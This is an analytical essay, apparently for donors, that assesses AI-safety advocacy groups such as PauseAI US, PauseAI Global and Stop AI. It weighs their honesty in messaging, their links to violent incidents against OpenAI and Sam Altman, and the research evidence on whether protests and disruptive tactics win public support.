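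But Makanju, of OpenAI, told Bloomberg that the old rule was "essentially a blanket prohibition on military" and that many people thought it ruled out projects like these. Semafor's *OpenAI is working with the Pentagon on cybersecurity projects* called the new work a dramatic change. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that the new wording might allow OpenAI to support military operations as long as it avoided weapons, narrowly defined. Samin was probably right that the policy did not bind the company, but too quick to treat the change as mostly a matter of readability. Elmore had a real change to protest against and could have described it accurately in the flyer.

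#### What the 2026 contract changes

OpenAI's military work did grow. By October 2024 it had hired a senior employee from Palantir, a company with many military contracts, and appeared to be moving into defence work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024). In February 2026 it agreed to supply AI to the Pentagon for classified use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that allows the department to use the system for "all lawful purposes".

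OpenAI says it will not allow mass surveillance of Americans, the direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract's weapons clause is narrower, forbidding the system to direct autonomous weapons independently only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that supplying the models only through the cloud closes this gap, because fully autonomous weapons would need them on the device. In March, OpenAI and the department added an explicit ban on deliberate surveillance of Americans.

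Elmore argued in 2024 that cybersecurity work would lead to more military work. She was right, and a donor may reasonably think better of her foresight. But people who read the flyer in 2024 needed to know what OpenAI was doing then, and the contract does not change that. Elmore could have told them that the work was on cybersecurity and that she expected it to go further. Samin had suggested nearly the same wording, which would have been accurate in 2024 and impressive two years later. The contract also supports his point that OpenAI could negotiate separate terms with the Pentagon, regardless of its public usage policy.

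### The claim about cyberattacks

Samin's other example is PauseAI Global, whose website, he says, once suggested that bad actors would more likely than not use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause societal collapse, though not extinction. He thought anyone with some experience of computer security would find this absurd and dismiss whatever else the group told them. After he spoke to the group's leaders, they edited the page.

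Nobody has suggested that PauseAI Global made this claim in bad faith. The fault was overconfidence, which is harder to prove than a wrong word because a forecast can't be checked against a document. Experts can still judge whether the evidence supports the stated probability, and a group should consult some of them before publishing such numbers.

The correction counts in the group's favour, since its leaders changed their minds after talking to a critic. Samin found it only partly reassuring. He was not sure the group had any way to catch such claims before publication, and a knowledgeable critic will not always be available. However, a donor should not count this as a second case of misleading messaging by PauseAI US, because a separate organisation made the claim. Samin drew this distinction when he advised Dickens to at least choose PauseAI Global over PauseAI US.

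### Groups that hide their concern about extinction

Other critics think that cautious groups are the dishonest ones. They complain that people who privately fear extinction talk to officials about milder problems, or support weaker measures than they think necessary, because they want to look respectable. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, the founders of the AI company Conjecture, made this argument to people in AI safety in their essay *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023).

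Dickens made similar complaints in his 2024 review. He was 75% confident that the reports he read from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that works on extreme risks, were not good. He wrote that it might be trying to build influence by producing long, serious-looking reports that nobody could reasonably disagree with. He would disapprove of this as deceptive, and he also expected it to achieve less than reports with usable proposals. He found the word "extinction" in only one place in the publications of The Future Society, another policy group, in a list of challenges that the report never returned to.

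Dickens was harder on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in government offices and think tanks. Politico had alleged that the institute was secretly trying to make governments care more about existential risk. Dickens disliked the secrecy, but he also doubted that the fellows were reducing the risk at all. Among the fellows' writings that the institute highlighted, six looked relevant to AI. He judged three of these perhaps marginally useful, one irrelevant and two likely harmful. He thought it slightly more likely than not that the world would be better off without the institute. Samin, who had severely criticised PauseAI US, gave Horizon $2,500 that year, hoping it would place people who cared about others in influential jobs.

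Groups sometimes have reasons other than concealment for not mentioning extinction. A think tank's staff may disagree about the risk, or an official may have asked it about something else. One commenter on Dickens's review argued that people in government often use careful phrases that look empty to outsiders but that colleagues understand. Others pointed out that much policy work is confidential. Dickens made a similar mistake about MIRI, writing that it did not plan to address policymakers, and corrected himself when someone from MIRI told him that it already did.

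The complaint is much stronger if a group tells donors that it exists to prevent extinction and tells legislators that it is worried about fraud and unemployment. Both statements may be true, but the legislators will get the wrong idea of what the group wants. Donors are well placed to notice this because they have heard the other version. A donor who refuses to fund PauseAI US because it left out the word "cybersecurity" should apply the same standard to a think tank that deliberately leaves out "extinction". The think tank's omission may even do more damage if discovered, because people who already suspect AI safety of being a covert lobby will feel vindicated.

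In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Dickens (2025) wrote that AI safety groups had often looked as if they would prioritise existential risk and then done something unrelated or harmful. He now prefers groups that loudly and credibly state their concern about misaligned AI (AI with the wrong aims). This is a sensible way to avoid hidden agendas, but a group that is open about its purpose can still exaggerate or be careless with facts about its opponents.

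### Is honesty a limit or a cost?

Some donors will not fund deliberate deception, however much good it might do. Samin's original complaint referred to violations of deontology, the view that some duties hold regardless of results, although he also argues that lying for a pause would lead to worse results. Dickens says that intentional deception is close to a dealbreaker for him.

Other donors estimate the harm from dishonesty and weigh it against the benefits. Suppose a misleading slogan raises a group's chance of winning a law worth 100 units from 10% to 11%, which adds 1 unit to the group's expected impact. If there is a 20% chance that people will find out, and the group and its allies would then lose 10 units of influence, the expected loss is 2 units, and the slogan is a mistake. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the expected loss is half a unit, and the slogan does more good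 than harm. A donor who treats honesty as a limit would still refuse to fund it.

A group is badly placed to make this calculation for itself. Its staff want the slogan to work and have little idea how often people see through it. They also bear only part of the loss, because other groups bear the rest. The commenter who analysed the flyer also said that readers tend to do nothing when both sides of a dispute seem full of spin. This usually helps the more powerful side, and AI companies can afford far more publicity than their critics. Dickens argues that honesty helps people who are right more than people who are wrong, while power is equally useful to both. Even a donor who cares only about results should therefore usually want advocacy groups to treat honesty as a fixed rule and not reconsider it for each campaign.

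It is hard to decide where the limit should lie. If it covers every misleading sentence, hardly any organisation or reviewer will pass. Dickens's survey, for example, described the Centre for the Governance of AI as focusing mainly on technical research. When readers objected, he agreed that this looked wrong and could not remember why he had thought it. If the limit covers only proven intent to mislead, it will almost never apply, because outsiders can't see what an author was thinking.

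A donor could instead refuse to fund any group that knowingly publishes something misleading, or that leaves it uncorrected after someone has clearly explained the problem. The donor would weigh honest errors against the group's expected impact. Under this rule the "charter" mistake matters little, because Elmore corrected it quickly and openly. The missing detail about cybersecurity is a closer case. A donor who believes Samin's warning was clear could reasonably refuse to fund the group, while one who believes Elmore misunderstood it would treat the flyer as an honest error.

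### One error or a pattern?

A new gift pays for future campaigns, so an old flyer matters to a donor mainly as evidence of what the group will do next. Dickens read the exchange between Samin and Elmore before publishing his donation plans, and reread it when Samin objected to the plans. He thought both had handled the argument badly. He agreed that the message was misleading, but did not think it was especially egregious and saw no sign that Elmore had meant to mislead. He lowered his expectations of the group's future protests somewhat, but thought a single mistake was only weak evidence of more.

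He could imagine a more competent protest group that would not have made this error, but he thought PauseAI US was better than most protest groups that could exist. PauseAI's other materials seemed good to him, though he had not looked at them deeply. The dispute did not change his ranking, and he donated to both PauseAI US and Samin's fund. When he chose PauseAI US again in 2025, he noted that its protests had not yet gained traction and that its lobbyist was less experienced than some others, but he raised no concern about its honesty.

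His reasoning is sound if the flyer was an exception, which a donor can learn only by checking other campaigns. Suppose that careful groups mislead people in 5% of their campaigns and careless groups in 40%. These invented figures show how much the number of campaigns matters. A donor who starts 80% confident that a group is careful should revise that confidence as follows.

| What the donor finds | Chance that the group is careful |
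|---|---|
| The only campaign checked is misleading | 33% |
| 1 of 10 campaigns is misleading | 97% |
| 2 of 10 are misleading | 71% |
| 3 of 10 are misleading | 16% |

Finding one misleading campaign out of ten should make the donor more confident in the group than before, because a careless group would probably have produced about four, but finding three should make the donor far less confident. The first row exaggerates the bad news if the donor heard about the campaign only because someone complained, since people rarely report accurate campaigns. Neither Samin nor Dickens has published such a count for PauseAI US. A donor could make one in an afternoon by choosing ten of the group's announcements at random and comparing them with the news reports they rely on.

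It also matters which side the errors favour, because honest mistakes should sometimes help the group's opponents. In February 2024 the false word and the missing detail both made OpenAI look worse, as one would expect from a group that wants to win, whether or not it means to mislead. If ten announcements contained four errors and all four hurt the same opponent, a donor should suspect that the pattern was not just chance.

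A donor can also ask what the group changed afterwards. Elmore was handling the media almost alone in early 2024, and she resolved that her first employee, as well as the volunteers, would check all communications. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* says that PauseAI US now has a staff of three, so it has less excuse for such an error. It already vets protest signs and turns away any that could seem to suggest violence, which shows that it can enforce a standard before the public sees the material. A donor could ask whether someone unfamiliar with the story also reads its press releases, since the proofreaders in 2024 missed the problem because they already knew the story.

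Evidence of intent is much harder to get. An internal message showing that an organiser expected people to misunderstand a slogan, and wanted them to, would justify refusing a grant even if it concerned only one campaign. A policy of accepting misleading claims when they draw a crowd would also justify refusal. Elmore, by contrast, wrote that she had failed to meet her own standards of accuracy and would hold PauseAI US to them. But she rejected Samin's proposal that the effective altruism community create mechanisms to prevent such mistakes, arguing that PauseAI US was not an effective altruist organisation and did not need that community's approval. Donors who want an outside check on its accuracy will therefore have to ask for one themselves.

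## How far should violence at the edge of a movement count against its groups?

Sam Kirchner, whose group No AGI joined PauseAI US at the February 2024 protest, went missing in November 2025 after allegedly threatening to murder people at OpenAI. Less than five months later, someone firebombed the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the man accused of it had posted on PauseAI's public chat server. Some critics hold campaigners partly responsible. A donor needs to know whether the groups made violence more likely, and how much the association harms the groups even if they didn't.

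### The lockdown at OpenAI

Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 with Guido Reichstadter, who had a long history of civil disobedience. According to the group's statement, quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Kirchner assaulted a member who had refused him access to its funds. He also made remarks renouncing nonviolence, and the member feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company staff. Stop AI expelled him and told the police. Members were still in contact with him on the evening of 20 November, but the next morning they found his home unlocked and empty.

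Shortly before 11 a.m. that day, police received a call about a man making threats near OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Callers said he had threatened to "murder people" at several of the company's offices (Goldman 2026, *Pause AI and Stop AI*). OpenAI told staff to stay inside and to remove their badges when they left. Its security team saw no sign of an active threat, and there were no reports of injuries at the company. Kirchner was due in court that day in a case about blocking OpenAI's doors. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* notes that a judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he failed to appear. He was still missing in mid-April 2026.

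### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a Molotov cocktail set fire to a gate at Altman's home. Less than an hour later, a man tried to break the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. Neither incident injured anyone.

Prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with two counts of attempted murder and several arson and explosives offences. They allege that he travelled to California with a gun, a knife and a list of targets (SF District Attorney, *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder*, 2026). He also faces federal charges. He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson in state court, the Associated Press reported on 5 May 2026.

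A man was accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. His public defender called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026) and later said the man had been suffering from acute psychosis. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could make him eligible for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution, but his lawyers were not requesting it at that time. The allegations were still unproven, and the judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there was enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

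Police were also looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a young woman phoned Moreno-Gama's hotel two days before the attack to request a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

### What links the two men to the groups?

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none explicitly called for violence, although moderators warned him about one ambiguous message. It also says he had no role in the organisation, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. In December 2025 he wrote on the server that it was "time to actually act". He used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist", according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could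 ‘Lead to Human Extinction’*. The name alludes to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels.

He also joined Stop AI's online forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Stop AI says he stopped posting after someone told him it would. PauseAI US was even less connected to him. Elmore told Goldman that the Discord server belonged to the global organisation and was separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organise.

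Kirchner's connection to Stop AI was much closer, since he co-founded the group and spoke for it. Both founders had earlier been involved in PauseAI. Elmore says she "kicked them out" because they wanted to break the law, for example by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. PauseAI US says it has never worked with Stop AI. A donor should therefore hold Kirchner's conduct against Stop AI far more than against PauseAI US, which had parted with him over something much milder than threatening to kill people.

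### Can talk of extinction radicalise people?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has also mapped the funding of AI-safety groups, thinks campaigners share the blame for violence even if they never call for it. People who keep hearing that everyone will soon die may come to see ordinary restraints as trivial. She thinks young, anxious followers looking for a purpose are especially vulnerable, and that one of them may eventually do something extreme.

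Some of what Stop AI's founders said fits her account. Kirchner said in a 2024 podcast interview that a criminal record didn't matter if everyone would soon be dead. He was defending sit-ins, but the same reasoning could excuse much more serious crimes. In September 2024 Reichstadter wrote that if people took precautions against AGI developers in proportion to the danger, many of them "would have a bullet put through their head". That December, almost a year before the lockdown, Weiss-Blatt asked publicly whether Stop AI was creating the next Unabomber. The Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, spent nearly 20 years sending bombs to people he associated with modern technology.

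Weiss-Blatt deserves credit for foreseeing trouble at Stop AI, but her case against PauseAI US is weaker. She cites a documentary in which Elmore holds a sign saying that humanity can't survive AI smarter than people, but she accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. In Techdirt, she also tells readers not to confuse Stop AI with PauseAI or ControlAI.

It is much harder to show that any group's rhetoric influenced Moreno-Gama. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, points out that nobody knows whether PauseAI's language affected him or he joined the server because he was already afraid. A forum for people worried about AI will attract some of the most frightened people whether it calms them or makes them more afraid, so his presence there is weak evidence for either. He also had sources for his fears that he could have read if PauseAI had never existed. According to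 RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), the document he allegedly carried cited Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had said that very powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 and that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly.

The AI industry's optimists may contribute to extremism too. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that people can become desperate when they hear that AI is both inevitable and disruptive.

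#### Lawful groups and extremists

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warns against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He told Goldman that it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups. He also thinks that ignoring people's grievances makes violence more likely. He cites the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

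Violence against technology also has causes other than fear of extinction from AI. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes sabotage and terrorist attacks in Europe and North America, including an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, 2026) warns governments against treating legitimate concerns about technology as a security threat. An analysis for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise describes PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of real public concern that do not necessarily lead to radicalisation.

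Lubrano is right that a lawful group is not guilty just because a violent person shares its fears. But Weiss-Blatt could accept this and still argue that some ways of describing the danger are riskier than others. In a related defence, *You Can't Trust Violence*, on the discussion site LessWrong, suggests that movements usually turn violent because others violently oppress them, and seldom because of ideology alone. It then mentions an exception, people who bombed abortion clinics because they believed they were preventing murder. Someone who believes that an AI company is about to kill everyone could reason in the same way.

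#### Do peaceful groups prevent violence?

Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's current leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising matters more after the attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do". PauseAI similarly argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint.

The argument that peaceful groups divert people from violence is plausible but almost impossible to test. If the allegations are true, Moreno-Gama had found two groups that campaign peacefully, and neither stopped him. Kirchner is a more troubling example because he had spent over a year in Stop AI's campaign. Other people were frightened enough to turn violent but joined a march instead, and there is no way to tell how many.

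### What should a donor count?

As with any other harm, a donor should count only how much a group raises or lowers the chance of violence. Even if an attack would have happened anyway, the group's link to the attacker may damage its own reputation and its allies', and the donor should count this too.

Suppose a group reaches 1,000 frightened people. Without the group, each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, so the expected number of attacks would be 0.1 a year. The group gives 900 of them a peaceful outlet, which halves their chance of attacking, but its rhetoric makes the other 100 more dangerous. The expected total falls to 0.095 attacks a year if those 100 become five times as likely to attack, but rises to 0.105 if they become six times as likely.

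Suppose also that an attack does 20 units of harm, including injuries and lost trust in AI safety. If reporters can connect the attacker to the group, the harm rises to 23 units. All these numbers are invented.

| | Expected attacks a year | Harm from each attack | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group | 0.1 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Group raises some people's risk fivefold | 0.095 | 23 | About 2.2 |
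| Group raises some people's risk sixfold | 0.105 | 23 | About 2.4 |

In the fivefold case, the group prevents some violence but still increases expected harm because of the damage to reputations. A donor who counted only attacks would miss this harm, but would greatly exaggerate it by blaming the group for every attack by someone it had reached. Real attacks are also too rare to show which case is correct, since one attack every 10.5 years looks much the same as one every 9.5 years.

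With these numbers, the added harm is less than half a unit a year, which is small compared with the 10 units of expected benefit from the earlier advocacy group's chance of winning a law. But if each attack did 50 times as much harm, perhaps because it led a government to dismiss all warnings about AI, the added harm in the sixfold case would be about 21 units a year and the group would be net-negative. The donor therefore needs to estimate both how likely the group is to inspire an attack and how badly one attack would damage the whole field.

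#### The cost to reputation

The damage after the April attack was real, although nobody has measured it. Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Elmore flew to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and landed to find people asking about the attack. Mowshowitz describes a White House official treating talk of AI's consequences as incitement. PauseAI and Stop AI disagree about breaking the law, but their similar names made people more likely to confuse them.

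Only damage that would not have happened without a group should count against it. If PauseAI had had no public server, commentators could still have blamed Yudkowsky's book, as Weiss-Blatt did, or someone else who warns of extinction. But a public server gives them something more specific to point to, and membership figures and screenshots spread quickly.

Opponents who would make the accusation on almost any evidence also cause some of the damage. If donors abandoned a group whenever a stranger on its server committed a crime, they would let such opponents, and violent people, influence which groups survive. The Future of Life Institute, PauseAI's largest single funder, condemned the attack the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), and still listed its grant to PauseAI US in May.

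### Which safeguards can a donor check?

A group can control whom it trains, what it publishes and how it responds to warning signs, but not everyone who agrees with it. Most of what donors know about these three groups' safeguards comes from the groups themselves.

| | PauseAI Global | PauseAI US | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Condemns violence, intimidation and harassment | Volunteers sign an agreement to be nonviolent and obey the law | Rejects violence, including against property, but has carried out illegal blockades |
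| Vetting and moderation | Warned Moreno-Gama about an ambiguous message | Vets volunteers and protest signs | Told Moreno-Gama that talk of violence would get him banned |
| Removals | Banned Moreno-Gama after the attack | Says it removed Stop AI's future founders over illegal tactics | Says it removed both its founders in 2025 |

Written rules are easy to adopt, so a donor should give more weight to decisions that required a sacrifice from the group. PauseAI US gave up two committed activists. Stop AI reported its co-founder to the police and alerted security staff at the major AI companies, which was responsible and must have been painful. But it had been slow to act on its founders' language. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, Stop AI says it removed them after "provocative statements regarding violence". Reichstadter's remark about bullets dates from September 2024, and a press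 notice still listed him among the "Stop AI defendants" 14 months later.

Expelling a member protects the group more than it protects the public. The two men whom PauseAI US removed later started a more radical group, and Kirchner vanished within days of leaving it. Someone who loses their community may also lose the people most likely to notice that something is wrong. A donor should ask whether anyone stays in touch with an expelled member who seems dangerous, and when the group would call the police.

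Moderators need a similar plan. A person who asks whether talk of violence is allowed may be curious, joking or dangerous, and a moderator who simply answers "yes, you'd be banned" will not find out which. Volunteers cannot investigate every strange message, but they can refer the worrying ones to someone with training. They should also save messages before banning anyone, which takes little effort and preserves evidence. After the April attack, a PauseAI moderator began deleting Moreno-Gama's messages as part of the normal process for banning a user, and stopped once the group realised that investigators might need them.

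Donors can also read what a group's leaders post. Mowshowitz thinks campaigners should stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and stop suggesting that companies brought violence on themselves. He thinks it is fine to say that building superintelligence would probably kill everyone if the speaker believes it. This distinction is useful because it lets campaigners be honest about extinction without presenting particular people as would-be killers. Elmore's sign is acceptable by this standard, but Stop AI's description of OpenAI's work as "attempted murder" is not. Mowshowitz also thinks PauseAI should take the effects of its rhetoric more seriously. He objected when, straight after the attack, it presented itself as the peaceful path that makes such extremes avoidable.

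On this evidence, the attack on Altman's home should slightly lower a donor's estimate of PauseAI Global's impact, mainly because of the damage to its reputation, and should lower the estimate for PauseAI US even less. Kirchner's conduct and the founders' statements count heavily against Stop AI, although its new leaders may prove more careful. Evidence from the criminal case could change these judgements. If it showed that a group's staff had encouraged Moreno-Gama, or had known of a plan and kept quiet, donors should stop funding that group.

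## Do protests and campaigns win support, or do they backfire?

Large, peaceful protests have usually helped their causes in the United States, according to the best studies. Researchers know much less about disruptive protests, or about protests as small as those that AI-safety groups hold.

The effect of a protest is hard to measure because people protest most where their cause is already popular. If a town holds a big rally and later votes for the protesters' party, the rally may have changed the vote, or the town may have been moving that way anyway. Researchers can't assign protests to towns at random, but the weather sometimes changes turnout in a way that is close to random.

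### How rain can show what a protest did

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, studied the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that held rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people took part, in 542 counties, and turnout was lower where it rained. Once the researchers had accounted for how rainy each place usually is in April, rain on the day was roughly random, so they could estimate the rallies' effects by comparing wet counties with dry ones.

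In the 2010 midterm elections, counties where it had rained on the rallies cast about 104 fewer Republican votes per 10,000 residents. The study's estimate of 12.6 extra votes per protester implies that rain kept only about 8 people in 10,000 at home. Members of Congress whose districts had large protests also voted more conservatively afterwards, and this effect did not fade.

Rain lowered the Republican vote but did not raise the Democratic one, so the rallies seem to have brought out supporters more than they converted opponents. Madestam and colleagues think people who met at the rallies formed local groups, which went on recruiting until the election.

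The method works only if rain on the day affected the election solely through the protests. If wet counties had already been drifting away from the Republicans, the method would wrongly attribute that trend to the rallies. But rain in April 2009 did not predict how counties had voted in 2008, which suggests that wet and dry counties were not very different to begin with.

Neighbouring counties also share weather and often politics, so data from 2,758 counties provide much less evidence than 2,758 separate trials would. A statistical test that ignores this will too often show effects that don't exist. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with rain on hundreds of other dates, when there were no rallies. None of the dates from 1980 to 2008 produced a cumulative effect as large as the one estimated for the day of the rallies.

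The method measures only differences between places, which is a more serious limit for donors. If television pictures of the rallies had put off as many voters in wet counties as in dry ones, the comparison would not have shown the loss. Critics of AI protests mostly fear this kind of nationwide damage, among officials and journalists who see the coverage wherever they live.

### Do other protests show the same effect?

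In *Do Protests Work?*, Dickens (2025) looked for every study that used such a natural experiment to measure real-world results, and found five. Dickens, a donor to PauseAI US, disclosed that he would prefer to find that protests work.

| Protest | What the study found | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tea Party, 2009 | More Republican votes where it stayed dry | Measures only local differences |
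| Violent protests, 1960s | White voters' support for Democrats fell by 5.6 points | Very uncertain size |
| Black Lives Matter, 2020 | Democratic vote share rose by 2.7 points | Rain before the protests "predicted" the result too |
| Women's March, 2017 | Vote share of female candidates rose by 2.5 points | Rain alone did not predict attendance |
| Earth Day, 1970 | Fewer birth defects a decade later; slightly greener opinions | The change in overall opinion could be chance |

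The Black Lives Matter study, by Klein Teeselink and Melios, shows how the method can fail. They tested nine periods other than the main weeks of protest, and in six of them rain appeared to affect the 2020 election. Rain a month before the protests had nearly as large an apparent effect as rain during them. Klein Teeselink and Melios suggest that a wet spring is often followed by a wet June, but Dickens was not convinced and left their result out of his totals.

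Rain did not keep people away from the Women's March, so Larreboure and González let a statistical procedure pick the weather measures that best predicted attendance. This is legitimate, but it gives researchers more choices and makes mistakes harder to spot. Dickens also noticed that the paper's text and table disagreed slightly about the main result.

Hungerman and Moorthy's Earth Day study passed its checks best. Rain on 22 April 1970 predicted birth defects in the 1980s, while rain on the surrounding days did not. But the study found a clear change in only one of the five pollutants it examined, so it is uncertain how the demonstrations would have made babies healthier.

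Dickens combined the Tea Party and Women's March results and calculated that a peaceful protest had practically no chance of reducing support. He rightly warned readers not to take that number too seriously, since two successful protests are very little evidence of how often protests fail. When he added a violent protest to a pool of three peaceful ones, the calculated chance of a negative effect rose to 20%. The estimated effect per protester fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant when he assumed that, for each published result, an unpublished study had found no effect.

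Overall, he was 90% confident that protests work in some contexts. That seems fair for large, peaceful American marches. But researchers choose to study famous protests, partly because those have enough data, so the research probably leaves out protests that fizzled out or annoyed the public.

#### Social Change Lab's reviews

Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, reached similar conclusions from a wider range of evidence. In its 2022 literature review, James Özden and Sam Glover had medium confidence that protests can shift votes by 2 to 5% and public opinion by up to 10%. They had low confidence that protests change policy, influence what policymakers believe or have lasting effects.

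The group also surveyed the British public before and after major protests and found no sign of a backfire, according to its report *Protest Movements*. A commenter on the report objected that its literature review rated evidence by the number of studies supporting a claim. If researchers ran 1,000 studies of something useless, about 50 would find a significant effect by luck, and under this system those 50 would look like strong support.

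Dickens agreed that the group had trusted some weak studies too much, but he endorsed its main findings. He did not assess the low-confidence claims because he thought none of the natural experiments had tested them. That is not quite right, since Madestam and colleagues measured how members of Congress voted, and the Earth Day study used surveys taken up to 23 years after the event. So a donor can be a little more hopeful about policy and lasting effects than either review suggests.

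Much of the other evidence that protests work is of the kind Dickens excluded. For example, Climate Emergency Fund's *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026) cites a finding that US states with more climate protests had lower carbon emissions between 1990 and 2007, after allowing for residents' ideology. But states where people care about the climate could easily have both more protests and lower emissions. The fund also pays for climate protests, so it has a reason to favour evidence that they work.

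### Does disruption help or hurt?

The table's study of 1960s protests, by the political scientist Omar Wasow, used rainfall to estimate the harm from violent protests but relied on ordinary correlations for peaceful ones. The evidence that violence backfired is therefore stronger than the evidence that peaceful protest helped. Princeton University's *How Violent Protests Change Politics* (2020) quotes Wasow's conclusion that peaceful protest won many of the things militants wanted "without splintering the Democratic coalition."

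No AI-safety group discussed here advocates violence, so donors need evidence about disruptive tactics such as blocking the doors of an AI company. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff tested how such tactics affect public support in six experiments, published in 2020. Participants read about or watched protests by various movements, and they supported a movement less if its members did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property.

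In a critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*, Özden points out that the researchers showed every participant a protest, whether moderate or extreme. In reality, far more people hear about the extreme one. If a moderate march wins over 2% of the 100,000 people who hear of it, it gains 2,000 supporters, while a blockade that wins over 1% of a million people gains 10,000.

This argument works only if the blockade wins people over at all. If it puts off 1% of a million people, the publicity loses the movement 10,000 supporters. The experiments show that extreme tactics do worse than moderate ones, but a donor also needs to know whether extreme tactics do worse than no protest.

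A group can also make itself unpopular and still help its allies. In two online experiments with 2,772 participants, published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg found that people supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one. The moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. This positive radical flank effect came from radical tactics rather than radical demands.

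If the same thing happened in AI safety, Stop AI's blockades could make PauseAI or ControlAI look sensible. But participants in the experiments were told clearly which group had done what, whereas voters who confuse PauseAI with Stop AI may blame both for a blockade. Radicals can also damage the movement's relationships, for example by making officials less willing to meet anyone from it, and an online experiment doesn't measure that.

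Property damage appears riskier than peaceful disruption. R Street's *When Protest Works and When It Backfires* argues that property damage lets the authorities shift attention from the protesters' complaint to their behaviour, and that it loses support mainly among people who were not already sympathetic. A small movement most needs to reach those people.

In a second review, on disruptive and violent protest, Dickens found mixed evidence on disruption. He considers Stop AI's blockades morally justified but is sceptical that they work. Donors have no good reason to assume either that blockades help or that they always backfire, but Stop AI's record on violence counts against it either way.

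### Are AI protests too small to matter?

Even PauseAI's 2026 march in London drew only about 300 people. On a single day in 2009, Tea Party rallies in 542 counties drew an average of 815 people per county. Dickens found no good evidence about protests as small as PauseAI's, although he suspects they help too.

The Tea Party estimate of 12.6 votes per protester does not carry over to a march of 300 people about AI. Tea Party supporters had a major party to vote for and an election 18 months away. Voters who want to pause AI have no such party, so even a persuasive march may not change how anyone votes. The movements in the natural experiments were also popular enough to draw large crowds across the country, and their demands were familiar. A protest that asks for something most people have never considered might be more likely to put them off.

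Some of the evidence is more encouraging for small groups. If the Tea Party rallies worked mainly because people met there and then organised locally, a march of 300 people could work the same way on a smaller scale. The rallies also seem to have energised people who already agreed with them, and AI protests might do the same for the many people who think AI is dangerous but treat it as a minor issue. Small protests can also be good value as publicity, since a dozen people with signs are often enough to get into the news, according to Dickens.

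Dickens thinks most of the expected value of AI protests comes from a small chance that they grow very large, either through their own momentum or because an event suddenly frightens the public. He was not surprised that the 2025 protests had no big visible effects, though he counted this as weak evidence against them. Critics can point to mass protests that grew with little preparation, such as those after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. A donor who accepts Dickens's argument is paying for an organisation that could make good use of a sudden rise in public concern. Such a donor should ask whether the group could train and supervise thousands of newcomers, because growth that fast would also attract more reckless people.

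The evidence from large protests gives no reason to expect small peaceful ones to turn the public against AI safety. A march that few people notice probably has little effect on public opinion either way. The greater risk is that it damages the group's standing with the few officials and journalists who do notice, which none of these studies measured.

### Which messages about AI persuade people?

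Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about extinction or more familiar harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. The researchers tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that familiar harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise more concern.

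This is useful evidence about attention, but it doesn't show what a group worried about extinction should say. A person who becomes worried about jobs may support retraining schemes or a tax on automation, neither of which would stop a company from building a dangerous system. To choose between the messages, a campaign would need to know how many people each one persuades to support the campaign's preferred policy.

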